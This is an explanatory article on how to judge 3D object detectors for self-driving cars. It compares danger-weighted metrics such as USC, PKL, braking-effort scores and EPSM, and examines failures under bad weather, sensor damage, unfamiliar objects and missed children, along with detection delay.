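The 2022 paper by Liao and colleagues acknowledges that a detector could count as perfectly safe under USC by putting every box just in front of the car, though the car would then never move. The paper presents the requirement as an addition to accuracy scores, and the 2026 version combines the two in a single score. The program averages USC over the matched boxes in each class and then over classes. The final score, NDS-USC, is the mean of that average and the standard nuScenes Detection Score.

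USC covers only boxes that match a label, so missed objects and phantom detections affect the NDS-USC average only through NDS, which doesn't weight them by danger.

When Liao and colleagues re-scored nine detector configurations on nuScenes, two that do well on the usual scores, the camera-only PGD and the camera-and-lidar BEVFusion, did worse on USC. A separate test gave a clearer result, using a detector that could combine the car's own lidar with roadside lidar at a junction near Munich. With ordinary IoU matching, adding the roadside lidar raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. With EC-IoU matching, which takes into account the side on which a box is wrong, mAP rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The roadside lidar helped the detector find more objects and report fewer false ones, but it also tended to make the boxes slightly too far from the car. When the car and the roadside each had both cameras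 and lidar, most of the improvement remained (60.9 to 68.4).

Engineers can also train detectors to favour the near side. Liao and colleagues trained PGD and another camera-only detector, PETR, for a few extra rounds with either the original training objective or EC-IoU. PGD's NDS-USC was 65.4 with EC-IoU and 64.2 with the original objective, and its mAP was 47.6 and 46.9 respectively. PETR also improved on both scores. The gains are small, but they show that a developer can get safer box positions without giving up accuracy. Liao and colleagues also report that NDS-USC follows simulated collisions more closely than mAP does, and that training the driving model SparseDrive with EC-IoU lowered its collision rate.

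### Scores based on a planner

Metrics that use object weights or box geometry depend on their designers' judgment of which errors matter. Philion and colleagues instead use a trained planner to measure how much errors matter. They run it twice on the same scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's, and compare the results. Their metric doesn't penalize errors that leave the plan unchanged.

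Their planner is a neural network that learned from about 1.2 million trajectories of cars in nuScenes. It takes a map and the boxes from the past two seconds. For each quarter of a second over roughly the next four, it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square around its present position. The score is the planning KL-divergence, or PKL:

$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\Bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\Big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s))\Bigr)$$

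Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position at a future time, $o^*$ is the set of labelled objects, and $A(s)$ is the set of objects that detector $A$ detects in the sensor data $s$. The KL divergence, $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A perfect detector therefore has a PKL of 0, and a higher PKL is worse.

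Suppose the planner, given the labelled objects, assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. A slightly misplaced box might change this to 80% and 20%, a divergence of 0.04. A falsely detected object in the car's lane might change it to 10% and 90%, a divergence of 1.76.

PKL penalises the errors that most drivers would worry about, although it has no explicit rules for doing so. Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from labelled scenes. NDS stayed roughly the same whichever five they removed, while PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They also used PKL to score the output of MEGVII, then a leading detector. The score was worst at a moment when a phantom directly ahead made a truck seem to be reversing towards the car, so the planner predicted that the car would stop. The moment with the best score included several phantom pedestrians,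 but they didn't affect the car's plan because it was waiting at a traffic light.

To check PKL against human judgement, Philion and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants watched pairs of two-second animations of the same scene with different detection errors and chose the more dangerous one. The study used 75 scenes in which PKL and a short-clip version of NDS disagreed. The participants' choices matched PKL's in 79% of 730 responses.

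This result supports the claim that NDS misses something people care about, but it provides little evidence about crashes. The team created the errors artificially, by shifting, resizing and deleting labelled boxes at random and adding one phantom per frame. The 79% also applies only to scenes chosen because the scores disagreed, and the scores agree on many other errors. Some participants may have misunderstood the task. Comments such as "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie was the car's name in the survey) suggest that they mistook a detection error for a collision.

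A planner-based score also depends on the planner. The square that Philion and colleagues' planner rated most likely was correct 19% of the time, and was on average 1.27 metres from where the car went. The method assumes that other road users won't react to the car. It can also overlook people who matter for reasons other than the planned path. The team points out that a driverless taxi needs to detect people on the pavement, who may be its passengers.

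*Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, by Ceccarelli and Montecchi, cites earlier experiments to show a more basic problem, which is that PKL can't distinguish between safe and hazardous departures from the reference plan. Slowing down for a phantom on an empty road and driving on towards a pedestrian the detector has missed both change the plan. Only the second is likely to kill someone, but PKL measures the size of the change in both cases.

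Their own results show how far PKL and mAP can diverge. On ten nuScenes scenes, two lidar detectors had almost the same mAP, 0.45 and 0.46, but mean PKLs of 79.0 and 3.5. A camera-only detector with an mAP of 0.32 had a PKL of 4.1. Perhaps the first lidar detector makes errors that would badly disrupt driving but that mAP doesn't reflect. Perhaps this particular planner handles that detector's style of output poorly, and another planner would do better. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and repeating it with several planners would take a lot of computing time, since the ten scenes alone took more than 20 days.

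Ceccarelli and Montecchi also observe that there had been little evidence that identifying the relevant objects improves driving. They tested this by changing which boxes reach the planner. They lowered the confidence threshold for boxes with high estimated criticality and raised it for the others. The first lidar detector's mean PKL fell from 79.0 to 42.6, and the second's from 3.5 to 3.3. These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same ten scenes they used for the results. They also judged the plans by PKL, despite its faults, and did not test them in actual driving.

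### Braking and steering effort

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express danger in physical units, without using a planner. They rate a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid hitting it, and a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose by braking for it.

The calculation is simplest for a stopped car straight ahead. If the approaching car travels at speed $v$ and takes a time $t$ to react, it covers a distance $vt$ before it starts to brake. If the stopped car was at a distance $R$, that leaves $R - vt$ in which to stop. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$, so the required braking is

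$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}$$

Kaul and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds for an automated vehicle, so a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 4.5 metres before braking. They cap the resulting deceleration at 10 m/s², about the hardest braking that tyres allow on a dry road, and sort it into four severity levels.

| Distance to the stopped car | Braking needed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
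| 40 m | 3.2 m/s² | moderate |
| 20 m | 7.3 m/s² | imminent |
| 14 m | 11.8 m/s², above the cap | imminent |

The car takes 1.3 seconds to go from 40 metres to 20, and in that time the required braking more than doubles. Below about 16 metres, braking alone can't prevent the crash. Since $R$ is the distance to the centre of the stopped car, the true gap is shorter and the real figures are somewhat worse.

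If the other vehicle is moving, the closing speed replaces $v$, and for missed objects the team also allows for acceleration. The score for a miss, which they call the maximum deceleration rate, is the hardest braking required during the miss. The score for a phantom, called false speed reduction, is the average braking it would require multiplied by how long it lasts. A phantom that would require gentle braking of 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while one that would require 6.4 m/s² for a second and a half scored 9.5 m/s.

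False speed reduction is therefore not the speed a real car would lose. The car in a recording never responds to the phantom, so the total keeps growing long after a real car would have stopped. The worst phantom in the study scored 200 m/s, or 720 km/h.

A third score gives the sideways acceleration needed to avoid a collision by steering. In one scene, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for 38 frames, and the required braking reached the cap. Steering round the vehicle would have taken only about 0.5 m/s², as in a gentle lane change. The calculation doesn't account for whether the neighbouring lane was free.

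Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three perception systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the criticality thresholds. This result is the most direct support for the view that mAP mostly measures errors that couldn't cause a crash.

The true share of harmless errors may be higher still. Before scoring an error, the program checks whether the car and the object could collide within five seconds if both accelerated, braked or swerved within normal limits. This check ignores lanes and barriers, so it doesn't exclude vehicles on the opposite side of the road. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were never in the car's path, and half of them stayed more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check that predicts a single path for each vehicle reduced the number of critical misses on nuScenes from 2,946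 to 47. However, it can overlook collisions that would happen if someone changed course, so the right number is probably in between.

Scoring misses and phantoms separately also shows the trade-off between them. On nuScenes cars, BEVFusion's phantoms added up to 4,723 m/s of false speed reduction, compared with 39,955 for the lidar detector CenterPoint and 60,242 for an older system, AB3DMOT. But BEVFusion also missed the most cars, and the cars it missed would have required the most braking in total. Part of this comes from the test settings, because Kaul and colleagues accepted every box with a confidence above 0.1, and the same cut-off can lead one detector to miss more objects and another to report more phantoms.

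### Adding the risk of injury

Hitting a lorry at walking pace is less serious than hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) presents an environmental perception safety metric that accounts for this difference by multiplying each object's criticality by the severity of a possible collision. Criticality depends mainly on the time to collision, and is close to 1 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and close to 0 at four. Any pedestrian within about five or six metres gets the full value of 1, because people on foot can change direction suddenly. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents, which take into account impact speed and, for pedestrians, age.

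The program counts the worst error sixteen times and the second worst four times, so that many good detections can't hide one dangerous miss. It then combines this object score with a lane detection score, again giving more weight to the lower of the two. Before some final adjustments, an object score of 0.2 and a perfect lane score combine to about 0.30, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary average.

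In the team's main example, a simulated car approaching a junction fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left, which then hits it. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, a common metric that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The car has detected most of the other vehicles around it, and F1 gives the missed one the same weight whether it is far away or about to hit the car.

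Gamerdinger and colleagues set up this failure on purpose. They used a statistical model of a lidar sensor instead of a real detector so that they could control what it missed, and all 159 of their test scenarios end in a crash. The average F1 score was 0.97 and the average object score was 0.70. These results show that a fatal error can occur despite a high F1 score, but not how often real detectors make such errors. Gamerdinger and colleagues say that accuracy and safety are strongly correlated in most scenarios, and that good perception usually scores high on both.

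### Who chooses the weights

The most common objection to all these scores is that someone has to choose the numbers in them. Physics does not determine whether the worst error should count sixteen times, or whether a serious injury should halve a score. Ceccarelli and Montecchi found that detectors ranked differently under different cut-offs, so a company could try all 1,500 combinations and publish the one that favours its detector.

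Supporters can answer that mAP also has hand-picked weights, such as an equal share for every class, and that these are just older and more familiar. Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommend deriving the cut-offs from the intended use before comparing detectors. A lower weighted recall might be acceptable for a car on a quiet motorway than for one in a city, where vehicles can approach from any angle. If a benchmark's organisers fixed the cut-offs in advance, nobody could pick them to suit a result.

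Researchers also disagree about whether some classes of object should count for more than others. Volk and colleagues penalise a missed cyclist more heavily than a missed car because the cyclist is more likely to die. Liao and colleagues argued in 2022 that a car should avoid hitting anything, and that all classes should count equally. The scores also flag different errors. Kaul and colleagues found that 42% of the missed objects that required braking of more than 3 m/s² never came within two seconds of a collision by the usual time-to-collision formula. A team that screened its recordings with that formula alone would have overlooked them.

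Engineers therefore have no agreed replacement for mAP for ranking detectors, and detectors that differ greatly in mAP usually keep the same order under the danger-weighted scores. Those scores are more useful for finding particular errors to fix. Kaul and colleagues recommend theirs for this purpose and advise against using it to certify a system as safe. The three systems they tested on nuScenes produced more than 130,000 separate errors on cars and trucks. Sorting these by required braking and then applying the stricter collision check leaves 47 critical misses, few enough for someone to watch every one.

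## The case that test data differ from the world of use

A benchmark score is an average over recordings that one team made in certain places with its own sensors. A deployed detector works in other weather, on other streets and among other people, and it may do much worse there. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it processes in use. Weighting errors by danger doesn't solve this problem, because the weighted scores come from the same recordings.

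A car must detect objects from farther away at higher speeds. Diviš and colleagues calculate that a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 93 metres from 130 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. But most of the driving datasets they examined have few labelled objects at long range, and KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset cover only city streets. A high score on any of these three is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on motorways.

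Researchers usually measure the effect of a shift by scoring the same detector on two test sets, one that resembles its training data and one that differs from it in a known way.

### Weather and darkness

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) provided a model for later weather tests in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They damaged test images from PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with 15 effects such as noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. The detectors had not trained on damaged images. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, kept 60% of its score on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, where many objects are small. The loss depended little on how much of the image changed. Artificial fog alters almost every pixel but leaves edges and textures in place, and it did less harm than wrong values in a few scattered pixels.

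Newer detectors have the same weakness. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that three recent YOLO versions and RT-DETR all lose accuracy steadily on COCO as the damage to the images gets worse.

Because artificial snow differs from real snow, Michaelis and colleagues also used photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. A detector trained only on clear-weather images scored 27.8 on clear images, 27.6 on rainy ones and 23.6 on snowy ones. Another, trained only on daytime images, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. The rain score is weak evidence that the detector works well in rain, because many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads.

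In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of this test. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on images of real fog, rain, snow and darkness from another dataset, ACDC. The scores below are mAP at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
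|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 31.6 |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 25.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 |
| DETR | 27.9 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 |

Every detector lost at least half its mAP at night. The losses were smaller for the most common objects, at 22–34% for cars and 35–49% for people. The overall drop was larger because the detectors nearly failed on trucks and buses, which count for half of the mAP even though the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people in clear daylight and 36% at night. About three quarters of the people it reported were real in both cases, so darkness mostly made it miss people rather than report people who weren't there.

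The fog column is a reason for caution about the method, because three of the detectors scored higher in fog, which can hardly make objects easier to find. The clear and foggy images come from different datasets, and the foggy ones show about four cars each, compared with eleven in the clear ones. The emptier scenes may have hidden much of the harm that fog did to detection, and the same could be true to some extent of the other columns.

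Darkness also reduced recall the most in *AegisBench* (2026), a test of drones that search for missing people. Three detectors lost all of their recall in low light but at most 11% in simulated rain.

A developer can fairly object that these experiments deliberately withhold bad conditions from training, whereas anyone building a car for night use would train it on night images. Even simple changes to training help. Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which makes a detector rely less on texture. Faster R-CNN's score on the damaged Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, still less than half its score on clean images, which barely changed (36.4 to 36.3).

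Developers also need real images of bad weather to check that the training worked, but such images are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one well-known test set, Foggy Driving, has 101 images. The shortage matters because poor visibility played a part in several Tesla crashes described later.

### Damaged sensor data

Detectors that combine cameras with lidar have a second source of information when one sensor performs poorly. The usual robustness tests for them are KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which Dong and colleagues published in 2023. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), these benchmarks apply 27 kinds of corruption to the original camera and lidar data but leave the training data clean.

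Some recent detectors do well on damaged data. *DepthFusion* (2025) describes a detector that averaged 68.7 NDS on such data, only 4.6 points below its score on clean data, and whose losses from simulated weather were under 3 points. An average over many kinds of damage can hide a large loss from one of them, but an average loss this small is still good evidence that two sensors make a detector sturdier than a camera alone.

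*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that all the camera-and-lidar detectors it tested lost much more accuracy when the lidar data were damaged than when the camera images were. Similarly, in *MSC-Bench* (2025), which tested six such detectors under 16 kinds of damage, the failure of a camera made little difference. These detectors seem to get most of their information from lidar, so a working camera is a poor substitute for it.

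Studies seem to disagree on whether more accurate 3D detectors also cope better with damaged data. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found a strong correlation between scores on clean and damaged data across 33 models, nearly all of them camera-only. *MSC-Bench*, which tested six detectors, found no strong correlation between clean scores and robustness. Six is a small sample, but the two studies may also have measured different things, because a detector can keep a larger share of its clean score and still score lower on damaged data. In the four bad conditions Mahin and colleagues tested, Faster R-CNN kept an average of 80% of its clear-weather score and YOLO11m kept 75%, but YOLO11m still had the higher average score, 51 to 45.

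Moving a sensor can also create a shift, as when a company fits its detector to a new vehicle. One track of a 2025 robotics competition tested 3D detectors on sensor placements that differed from those in training, and another moved detectors from one kind of robot to another. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), the organisers' report, says that the best of the 143 teams improved on strong baselines across the competition, but that combinations of shifts remain an open problem.

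### Other countries

The main studies of geography concern image classifiers, which give a whole photograph one label and draw no boxes. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) tested whether progress on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for classifiers, carried over to two large collections of photographs contributed by people around the world. It carried over only partly. As models improved on ImageNet, their accuracy rose 2.5 times as much on the usual test sets as on the worldwide photographs, and the gap in accuracy between regions nearly tripled.

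Part of the difficulty is that one word can cover objects that look very different. Dollar Street, a collection often used in this work, shows household objects from homes with monthly incomes between about $27 and $19,671, adjusted for local prices. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives an example in which the photograph labelled "bed" shows a straw mat. A classifier trained on images of mattresses on frames is unlikely to label it a bed.

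In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) tried to predict which of 27 ImageNet classifiers would do best on Dollar Street, without using any of its photographs. Their predictor measures how consistent a classifier's outputs are for two ImageNet pictures of the same thing, compared with two pictures of different things. Among classifiers with similar ImageNet accuracy, the more consistent ones still tended to do better on Dollar Street, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Models with similar benchmark accuracy can therefore perform differently in other countries, and a developer may be able to predict which will do better before deploying them there.

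It is uncertain how much of this applies to driving. A car looks much the same in most countries, and a detector needs to recognise far fewer kinds of object than an ImageNet classifier. But some vehicles are common only in certain regions. Training data from European or American cities may contain no auto-rickshaws, for instance.

### Unfamiliar objects

Ordinary detection benchmarks can't measure how a detector handles objects outside their list of classes. If a mattress lies in the road and "mattress" is not on the list, reporting it as some other obstacle counts as a false positive, even though the report might prevent a crash. CODA and similar datasets of unusual road scenes label such objects so that detectors can be tested on them.

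Detectors also do worse when a familiar class appears in an unfamiliar form. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 6,782 pictures of COCO's 80 classes from the internet, divided into bad weather, paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches and handmade objects such as toys and sculptures. A Faster R-CNN that scored 37.4 on COCO scored 25.1 in bad weather and 16.3 on the handmade objects. Cars will rarely need to recognise handmade animals, but people in costumes and vehicles with odd loads pose a milder version of the same problem.

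### Children and adults

Test sets also differ from the world in who appears in them. Using one dataset and two general-purpose detectors, Wilson and colleagues (2019) raised the concern that detectors might be less reliable at finding pedestrians with darker skin. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. Two annotators labelled the pedestrians' apparent age and gender, and one of the sets already had skin-tone labels. The researchers left out pedestrians who were largely hidden or less than 50 pixels tall, so they tested the detectors only on the easier cases.

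| Group | Share of pedestrians missed, average of eight detectors |
|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% |
| Children | 43.9% |
| Men | 20.3% |
| Women | 21.5% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and by a large margin. The differences by gender and skin tone were not significant on average, though three of the general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often than people with darker skin, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The skin-tone results come only from American images, because the European sets contained too few people with dark skin to compare.

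A gender gap appeared at night, when the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. By day they missed 17% of each. The gap for children also grew at night, to 25 points, but this is less certain because the only dataset recorded entirely at night has just 68 labelled children.

Children were scarce throughout, with 591 among the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label. Li and colleagues suggest that children's small size could also explain the gap. Both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. A direct test would compare children and adults whose boxes are equally tall. If the gap disappeared, sharper cameras would help more than extra photographs of children. Either way, an overall score barely reflects how well a system detects children, since they make up about 3% of the pedestrians.

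### Rankings that survive the shift

Much of this evidence also supports the defenders of leaderboards, because detectors tend to keep their ranking when conditions change. In Mahin and colleagues' table, YOLOv8n and Faster R-CNN swap places in rain, snow and darkness, but the rest of the order stays the same, and the best detector on clear days is also the best at night.

The classic result of this kind comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with photographs from the same website and period and the same kind of paid workers to check them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which wiped out about five years of progress, but the ranking hardly changed. The new accuracy followed a simple formula:

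$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Accuracy probably dropped because the new photographs were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of the candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. They argue against the explanation that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. Later models had had more opportunity for such tuning, so their gains should have shrunk on the new images, but each point gained on the old set corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. A slight difference in difficulty could therefore lower accuracy by 11 points, but the models that ranked higher on the old leaderboard were still the better ones.

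Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern in many other settings. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled both axes with a standard statistical transformation, the points often fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 98% of the variation between models on satellite images from later years, scored on the region of the world where each model did worst, and 88% on animal photographs from new camera locations. Older methods and modern neural networks fell on the same lines.

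Object detectors follow a similar but flatter line. Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 of them on the unusual pictures in COCO-O and found that the older designs kept about 45% of their COCO score, so a ten-point gain on COCO corresponded to a gain of four or five points on COCO-O. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 detectors on artificially damaged images and also found a strong correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on damaged ones.

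### Why the level can still be unsafe

A shift in the data preserves the ranking of models if it affects them all in a similar way, however much their accuracy falls. Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model of how this happens. Two classes of data are represented as round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier is a flat boundary between them. If the centre of each cloud lies $m$ standard deviations from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is $\Phi(m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

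Now suppose that a shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves their centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction almost always runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so that movement hardly matters. What remains is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

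This is a straight line on the stretched axes, and a model that was ahead before the shift is still ahead after it. But the error rates can change a great deal. The figures below are for $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$.

| Errors before the shift | Errors after it | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5.2 times |

The best model still ranks first, but its error rate has increased by the largest factor. An engineer who used its original 1% error rate to estimate the number of missed pedestrians would underestimate it by a factor of five.

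Li and colleagues' results show the same thing with real detectors. Rank the eight by the share of adults they miss and then by the share of children, and the two orders match except for two swaps between neighbours. But Faster R-CNN missed 5% of the adults and 26% of the children. A buyer would have been right to prefer it to most of the others, and wrong to assume that it would find 95% of the pedestrians outside a school. (These are misses in single images, and the child's box grows as the car approaches.)

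*SemSegBench & DetecBench* found an even sharper contrast between detectors' ranking and their absolute performance. It scored each of 61 detectors by its worst result on any single kind of image damage at medium strength. The detectors failed almost completely on a few realistic effects, including some kinds of fog and motion blur, so all of these scores were very low. The more accurate detectors still tended to rank higher, but even they performed too poorly under these effects to be much use to a driver.

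### Where the order changes

The pattern has exceptions, including some among detectors. Deformable DETR scores 44.5 on COCO and a version of Faster R-CNN scores 39.4, but on COCO-O's photographs of bad weather they score 30.2 and 30.3. Over all six types of picture in COCO-O, Faster R-CNN is ahead, 19.1 to 18.5. Mao and colleagues suspect this is because DETR-type detectors learn more of their rules for locating objects from the training data, while older designs use more hand-made rules, but they call the cause unsolved. The part of the network that extracts image features mattered more than any other. When the team put a newer version of this part in another Faster R-CNN, its score rose by 8.2 points on COCO and 8.5 on COCO-O. The COCO-O gain was about twice what the usual line would predict.

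Training on other data can also make a model perform better under new conditions than its score on the standard test predicts, because those data may include some of the new conditions. EVA, the leading detector on COCO-O, builds on a very large model trained this way. Mao and colleagues warn that such models may have been trained on pictures similar to those in COCO-O, in which case the benchmark does not test them under unfamiliar conditions.

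The clearest failure in Miller and colleagues' study involved models trained to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images from several hospitals, then tested on images from another hospital that stained and scanned its samples differently. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on images from the new one, so a leaderboard based on the familiar hospitals would have been useless for choosing between them.

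The fit of the straight line also depends on the type of damage. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to small photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation between models. Such noise changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs, the line explained 93%. This agrees with their mathematical model, which gives a straight line only if the shift preserves the shape of the clouds.

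*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the training labels are noisy and the data contain many irrelevant features, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on shifted data. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and those features may change in the new setting. The proof is for a simple linear classifier, so COCO's labelling errors may not have this effect on detectors.

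It is hard to predict which pattern a new setting will follow. Mahbub and Biswas compared 44 chest X-ray models on data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and on four outside collections. Accuracy on the NIH data predicted accuracy well on three of them, including one from Vietnam, with correlations of about 0.8. On the fourth, which covers only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.45. A hospital or car company can check a published ranking by running several of the ranked models on a sample of its own labelled data. The same sample gives a first estimate of the error rate, although measuring very rare failures takes far more data.

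## The case for judging the whole system instead of the detector

A company can't work out how often its cars will hit someone from the detector's error rate alone, even if it measured that rate on the roads where the cars drive. How a car brakes and steers also depends on a tracker, a planner and often a map and other sensors, and each of them can make a detection error harmless or make it worse. Some engineers therefore argue that a detector can't be called safe or unsafe on its own. In their view, changing only the planner could make a safe car dangerous, even though the detector and its mAP stayed the same.

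Weighting errors by danger answers only part of this objection, since most weighted scores are still computed on fixed recordings. The rest depends on how a working system handles particular kinds of error.

### Misses that last

Suppose two detectors each find 90% of the labelled pedestrians in a set of videos, with no false detections. Detector A misses everyone in every tenth frame, while detector B misses the same one in ten pedestrians in every frame. They have the same recall and average precision. With detector A, a tracker can use each pedestrian's last position and speed to fill in the missed frame, and the car's plan hardly changes. With detector B, the tracker has no earlier detections of the missed pedestrians to work from, so the car drives as if they weren't there.

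If misses were independent from frame to frame, a recall of 90% would be close to perfect, because the chance of missing a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. For detector B, that chance is one in ten. Frame-by-frame recall doesn't show which of these cases a detector is closer to. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists the difference between short and long gaps in detection as a critical issue that the usual metrics don't address.

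Real detectors seem to behave partly like A and partly like B. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) counted how many frames pass between an object's appearance and its first detection. If a detector finds an object with probability $p$ in each frame, independently, the average delay is $1/p - 1$ frames, or only 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. The delays of R-FCN, a common detector at the time, roughly followed this pattern, except that far more objects than expected had extremely long delays.

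The team then deleted the first five detections of every object from R-FCN's output. Its mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while the average delay rose from 9.0 frames to 13.8. Some published detectors also have delays that their mAP doesn't reflect. DFF, for example, saves computing time by fully processing one frame in ten and carrying the results forward to the frames in between. It had a higher mAP than a version of R-FCN that the team trained for only half as long (0.613 against 0.567), but it took slightly longer to find new objects (11.6 frames against 11.2). The videos came from a general collection, so these delays don't carry over directly to traffic.

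Tracking benchmarks help by scoring whole sequences, but Volk and colleagues point out that the usual tracking scores, defined in 2006, ignore how late a detection came and whether the object mattered. *CaTDet* (2018) reports delay alongside mAP, on the grounds that the first detection sets the response time.

A tracker can also make errors worse. Mao, Yang and Dally note that a detector that finds an object in every other frame has the same mAP as one that finds it only in the second half of its appearance. Most drivers would choose the first. But a tracker that requires four consecutive detections, like Schreier and colleagues', would never pass the first detector's objects to the planner, so the second detector would be the better choice.

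### Delay

Ordinary scoring compares a detector's boxes with the image they came from, however long the detector took. By the time a slow detector finishes, the street has changed. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed scoring the boxes against the world at the moment they are needed. Each time a new video frame arrives, their program compares the detector's most recent finished output with the labels for that frame. They tested this on 24 driving videos at 30 frames a second.

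| Detector and scoring | Time per image | AP |
|---|---|---|
| HTC, ordinary scoring | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| HTC, scored on arrival | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet on much smaller images, scored on arrival | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN on half-size images, scored on arrival | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Mask R-CNN on larger images, with scheduling and forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

HTC was among the most accurate detectors of its day, but its boxes arrived too late. RetinaNet kept up with the video only by working on images so small that it missed most objects. Without forecasting, the best detector was between these two in speed and accuracy. Adding a forecasting step, which moves each box to where the object should be by now, made a slower and more accurate setting the best choice. An engineer therefore can't pick the right detector without knowing whether the system uses forecasting. Even in a simulation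 with unlimited graphics processors, the score reached only 20.3.

The scheduling results also showed, oddly, that a detector can do better by waiting. Suppose it takes one and a half frames' time to process an image and has just finished the first one, at time 1.5. If it immediately starts on the image from time 1, it finishes at time 3, when that image is two frames old. If it waits for the image from time 2, it finishes at time 3.5, when that image is one and a half frames old.

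The drop from 38.0 to 6.2 overstates the problem for a car built today. The team used a graphics card from 2017, and RF-DETR now takes 17 milliseconds per image on newer hardware. AP also falls when boxes shift by small amounts that a planner could tolerate. But strict matching isn't the main cause of the drop, since HTC's score at an IoU of 0.5 fell about as steeply, from 60.5 to 11.1. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) argues that the task becomes much simpler once a detector finishes each image before the next one arrives. Engineers can then train it to predict the next frame. But *DaDe* (2022) warns that a detector built to predict exactly one frame ahead can fail badly if processing takes longer than planned, and that such delays have many causes in working software.

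### Feedback

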